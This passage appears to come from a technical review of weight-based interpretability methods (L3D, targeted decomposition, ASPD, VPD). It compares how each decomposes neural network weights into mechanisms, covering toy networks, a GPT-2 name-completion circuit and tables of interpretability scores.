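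Suppose a network computes 2x + 5y, and only one input is nonzero at a time. With squared error, the gradient points along (1, 0) when x is present and along (0, 1) when y is present, so L3D finds these two directions. They do not add up to the weights, (2, 5), because L3D gives every direction a length of 1 and an arbitrary sign. L3D would find the same directions if the weights were (2, 0), although the network would then ignore y. Ablation would correctly show that the weight on y has no effect. The methods differ here because a gradient measures the effect of changing a weight, which can differ from the weight's current effect.

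### Results on toy and real networks

L3D split the pentagon network into five rank-one directions that almost exactly matched its five features. The error was 19%, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference when several features are present. They then trained a network to turn ten inputs into ten different weighted sums through only five hidden neurons, so that circuits for different inputs had to share weights. L3D found one direction per input, with an error of 6.4%. The sums' coefficients recalculated from these directions correlated closely with the true ones (r² = 0.92).

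Another network had 30 inputs in six groups of five, with the inputs in a group always present or absent together. L3D could use up to eight directions and used six, one per group. Each group's circuit should have rank five, but rank-one directions reconstructed the gradients almost as well as rank-five ones, so a low reconstruction error does not establish a mechanism's true rank.

The hardest toy network squared each of five inputs, using four hidden layers. The directions again matched single inputs, but the error was 32%, probably in part because the 10% limit allowed only half a direction per input on average. Moving the weights along one direction mainly changed the matching output, though large moves began to affect the other outputs.

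Chrisman and colleagues used L3D to decompose one attention block of an 8-million-parameter language model trained on children's stories. With 100 directions, the error was 40%. Many directions had a recognisable theme, such as predicting "you" after "Thank" or "head" after "shaking his". For a block of MobileNetV3, a small image classifier, the error was 23%, but 40% of the directions were never used and many of the others were harder to interpret. The researchers call these results primarily qualitative. They used little computing power and did not score the directions blind, so the results show that L3D runs on real networks but not that it finds their mechanisms.

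### What a gradient at one point misses

Like APD, L3D uses the effects of small weight changes to predict the effects of large ones, and this prediction fails when a unit is saturated. For example, if a unit multiplies its input by a weight of 3 and caps the result at 1, the gradient with respect to the weight is zero on an input of 1, although removing the weight would lower the output to 0. L3D might still find this direction from inputs below the cap, such as 0.2, but it would not count the direction as active on an input of 1, where the unit's output is at its maximum.

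Chrisman and colleagues hope that random references will average out some irregularities of this kind, but random references can't help in this example because the gradient is zero for every one of them. The researchers also note that gradient estimates work surprisingly well in current models, perhaps because these models have more parameters than they need. A training method that packed circuits more tightly could remove this advantage.

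### Decomposing only what a task uses

Decomposing a model on a few inputs, as Christensen and Smith did with two sentences about athletes, takes less compute and still uses ablation tests. But narrow data leave much of the decomposition undetermined. If only one of the pentagon network's five features appears in the data, a component's weights for the other four never affect the output, so training can give them any values. Ablating that component could then change the output unpredictably on other inputs.

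In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) avoid this by training on two streams of text, one containing the target, such as code in a particular language, and the other ordinary training text. They split each weight matrix into a set of rank-one subcomponents and a catch-all component, which is whatever remains after subtracting the subcomponents. On target text, an adversary can remove the catch-all, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the output alone. On other text, the catch-all is always present. The penalty on causal importance applies to both streams but not to the catch-all, which therefore absorbs every mechanism that the target doesn't need.

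In the compressed-computation network, targeting three of the 100 inputs gave exactly three mechanisms for the input matrix. Training took about 500 steps instead of 2,500. Vigouroux and Sharkey then targeted CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, in the four-layer language model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed with VPD. This took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and gave 1,638 subcomponents. A model made only of these subcomponents stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, but matched it much less well on every other language tested, with divergences of at least 2.

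Vigouroux and Sharkey also decomposed a 12-layer model with 85 million weights outside its embeddings, using only the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers conventionally complete with "np" and "pd". Removing the subcomponents specific to one prompt erased that prompt's completion and left predictions on other text almost unchanged. Without the second stream of text, removing any subcomponent caused heavy side effects. When they swapped the writing directions of two pairs of subcomponents, the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". Training had not prepared the subcomponents for such a swap, so this is good evidence that they correspond to real connections in the model.

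However, a narrower target produces coarser subcomponents. On the two import prompts, the targeted decomposition of the four-layer model had 77 subcomponents, whereas the full decomposition uses 1,708 on the same prompts. Two subcomponents in the same matrix can merge if the model always uses them together in the same proportion on the target text. The catch-all can also absorb backup mechanisms. Vigouroux and Sharkey found preliminary signs of this in the CSS decomposition, and it would matter to anyone trying to erase every copy of a fact.

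### Tying weights to activation features

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, use a different approach for larger models. They argue that weights alone do not show which of the many possible decompositions a network uses, and that activations can narrow the choice because they show what information is present when a component acts. Ideally, each component would affect, or depend on, only a few activation features. Testing this directly would mean removing features and components one at a time and measuring every effect. With 36,864 of each, there are about 1.4 billion feature-component pairs.

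ASPD avoids these tests by pairing components with features in advance. For a weight matrix W with input x, it works as follows:

1. An encoder turns the residual stream r into a list of features, of which an average of 32 are active per token.
2. A decoder uses the active features to rebuild the residual stream. The result is r̂.
3. Each feature switches one rank-one component on or off. An active component c multiplies its writing direction u_c by v_c · x, where v_c is its reading direction.
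4. The contributions of the active components add up to ŷ, which should match the matrix's real output, Wx.

Training adjusts the encoder, the decoder and the components together to reduce

loss = ‖Wx − ŷ‖² + λ ‖r − r̂‖²

The first term is the local reconstruction error. It gives feedback on each component at the matrix itself, whereas in VPD the feedback comes from the component's effect on the final output, many layers later. The second term, weighted by λ, makes the switches a dictionary of activation features.

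A transcoder for a single matrix is a special case of ASPD in which the same vector determines both whether a component is active and which direction it reads. ASPD allows these to be two different vectors, so a feature for "names" can switch on a component that reads some other direction. ASPD does not require the components to add up to W, and does not test what happens when inactive components are only partly removed.

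### Completing a sentence with the right name

Cao and colleagues trained ASPD on all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, with 6,144 components per matrix. They then studied the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model completes with "Mary". Earlier research had identified which attention heads were involved, but not which parts of their weights. To connect components in different layers, Cao and colleagues computed a virtual weight, the overlap between one component's writing direction and another's reading direction. They multiplied this by how strongly the first component writes when the second is active, to account for how the model uses the connection.

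The components suggest the following sequence:

- One head copies the information that "went" follows a name. At the second "John", a later head uses this to attend to "went".
- Another head detects that "John" has occurred before.
- At "to", a head in a later layer receives both signals and attends to the second "John". Its output components suppress certain names and promote pronouns of one sex or the other.
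- This output steers the queries of another head, which attends to "Mary". A component for female names and words then promotes female names and suppresses male ones.

Cao and colleagues deleted pairs of query and key components from the weights, and the corresponding attention patterns weakened or disappeared. They also tested some of the components' labels on artificial text. For example, a component labeled as detecting repeated sequences responded much more strongly to the second copy of a random sequence than to the first.

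The explanation is incomplete. Cao and colleagues found no component specific to "Mary", and a component for female names cannot explain how the model would choose between Mary and another woman. They also found many similar components for tokens that follow a name, only a few of which mattered. They suggest feature splitting could be the cause. They measured how the deletions affected attention, not whether the model still answered "Mary", and they analyzed only one prompt.

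### Comparison with VPD in larger models

For a comparison with VPD, Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix each from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. They used intruder detection, in which guessing scores 0.20. They also used an editing test, in which they deleted the components that most affected a chosen feature in the matrix's output and calculated how much of the total change in features fell on the chosen one. The table shows this share as a multiple of the share for randomly deleted components.

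| Method | Intruder, GPT-2 | Intruder, Gemma | Intruder, Qwen | Editing, GPT-2 | Editing, Gemma | Editing, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

VPD scored near chance on the two larger models. Ignoring causal importances below 0.1, as Bushnaq and colleagues did when they introduced VPD, raised its intruder score to 0.53 on GPT-2 but only to 0.26 on Qwen. Adding the local reconstruction error to VPD's training helped only a little, so local feedback alone does not explain ASPD's advantage.

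However, the intruder scores provide little information about ASPD's weights, because an ASPD component counts as active whenever its feature is active, whatever the component reads or writes. A high score shows that the features are interpretable, but replacing all the reading and writing directions with random ones after training would not change the score.

The editing test does involve the weights. On Qwen, ASPD's multiple of 6.7 corresponds to only 5.3% of the total change falling on the chosen feature, compared with 5.0% for the transcoder and 2.0% for VPD. The transcoder's multiple is lower than ASPD's mainly because random deletions of its components did better. ASPD's edits are more selective than VPD's, but most of their effect still falls on other features.

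The comparison also favours methods that learn activation features, because the features in the editing test came from a sparse autoencoder. Cao and colleagues trained the autoencoder separately from ASPD, so ASPD was not scored on its own dictionary, but the two dictionaries have the same kind of objective. VPD is designed to preserve the model's final output no matter which unused components are missing, and none of the tests measured this. VPD's losses also had the same relative weights for all three models, although the models differ greatly in size. The results are evidence that VPD does not transfer easily to larger models, but not that it can't work on them.

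In Qwen-3-8B, Cao and colleagues decomposed only one matrix, which has about 17 million weights, or 0.2% of the model. The largest model they decomposed throughout is GPT-2 small.

### Do the old problems return?

Critics of activation-based methods argue that a dictionary can describe activations well without matching the features a network uses. ASPD's second loss term rewards this kind of description. Cao and colleagues assume that the component paired with a feature will become very small if the matrix doesn't use that feature. That would deal with unused features, but not with features that divide a computation in the wrong places.

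In the earlier example of coloured shapes, an autoencoder learned one feature per combination, such as red squares. Two components, one for red and one for blue, would be enough for a matrix that reads only the colour. But with these features, ASPD can have separate components for red squares and red circles that both read the red direction and write the same output. Only one of them is active at a time, so the local reconstruction is still perfect.

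However, each of these two components contains the matrix's full response to red, so their sum contains it twice. Subtracting one from the weights removes the response for both squares and circles, and subtracting both reverses its sign. Requiring the components to sum to the original weights would have exposed the duplication, and ablation tests would have penalised it.

Cao and colleagues tried adding these requirements to the transcoder. On Qwen, its intruder score fell from 0.60 to 0.36 when the components had to add up to the matrix, and to 0.22 when they had to withstand random ablations. The new losses may have been badly balanced against the old ones. Another possible explanation is that the transcoder's readable components were not separable parts of the matrix, so training with the new losses would have removed them. Cao and colleagues still expect ablation losses to be valuable,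 partly because they should prevent feature splitting, but left adapting them to ASPD for later work.

### Assumptions, checks and costs

| Method | Main assumption | What training checks | Largest trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD, by its developers | Each input needs few rank-one pieces | Pieces add up to the weights; output withstands removal of unused ones | All 24 matrices of a 67-million-parameter model |
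| Targeted decomposition | The same, and the target text covers the behaviour | The same, with a catch-all for everything else | 12-layer model with 85 million weights outside its embeddings |
| L3D | Small changes to the weights predict large ones | A few directions rebuild each gradient | One attention block of an 8-million-parameter model |
| ASPD | Activation features mark the boundaries between jobs | Active components rebuild the matrix's output; features rebuild the stream | One matrix of Qwen-3-8B; all 72 of GPT-2 small |

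None of these checks guarantees that a component is a separate part of the network. VPD's comes closest to testing this, but its search for harmful ablations can miss some, and a longer search did find some it had missed. L3D's directions can rebuild a gradient without showing what the network would do if a mechanism were removed. ASPD's components can reproduce a matrix's output on the training text and still overlap in the weights.

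The three methods also save computation in different ways. L3D avoids running the model repeatedly with parts removed, but for every input it has to handle a gradient as large as the set of weights. ASPD uses the model only to get activations, so the computation per matrix does not grow with the number of later layers. Targeted decomposition still runs the whole model, but saves computation by using fewer subcomponents and training for less time. Only Vigouroux and Sharkey estimated their saving against a full VPD run, so there is no figure for L3D or ASPD to compare with their 7%.
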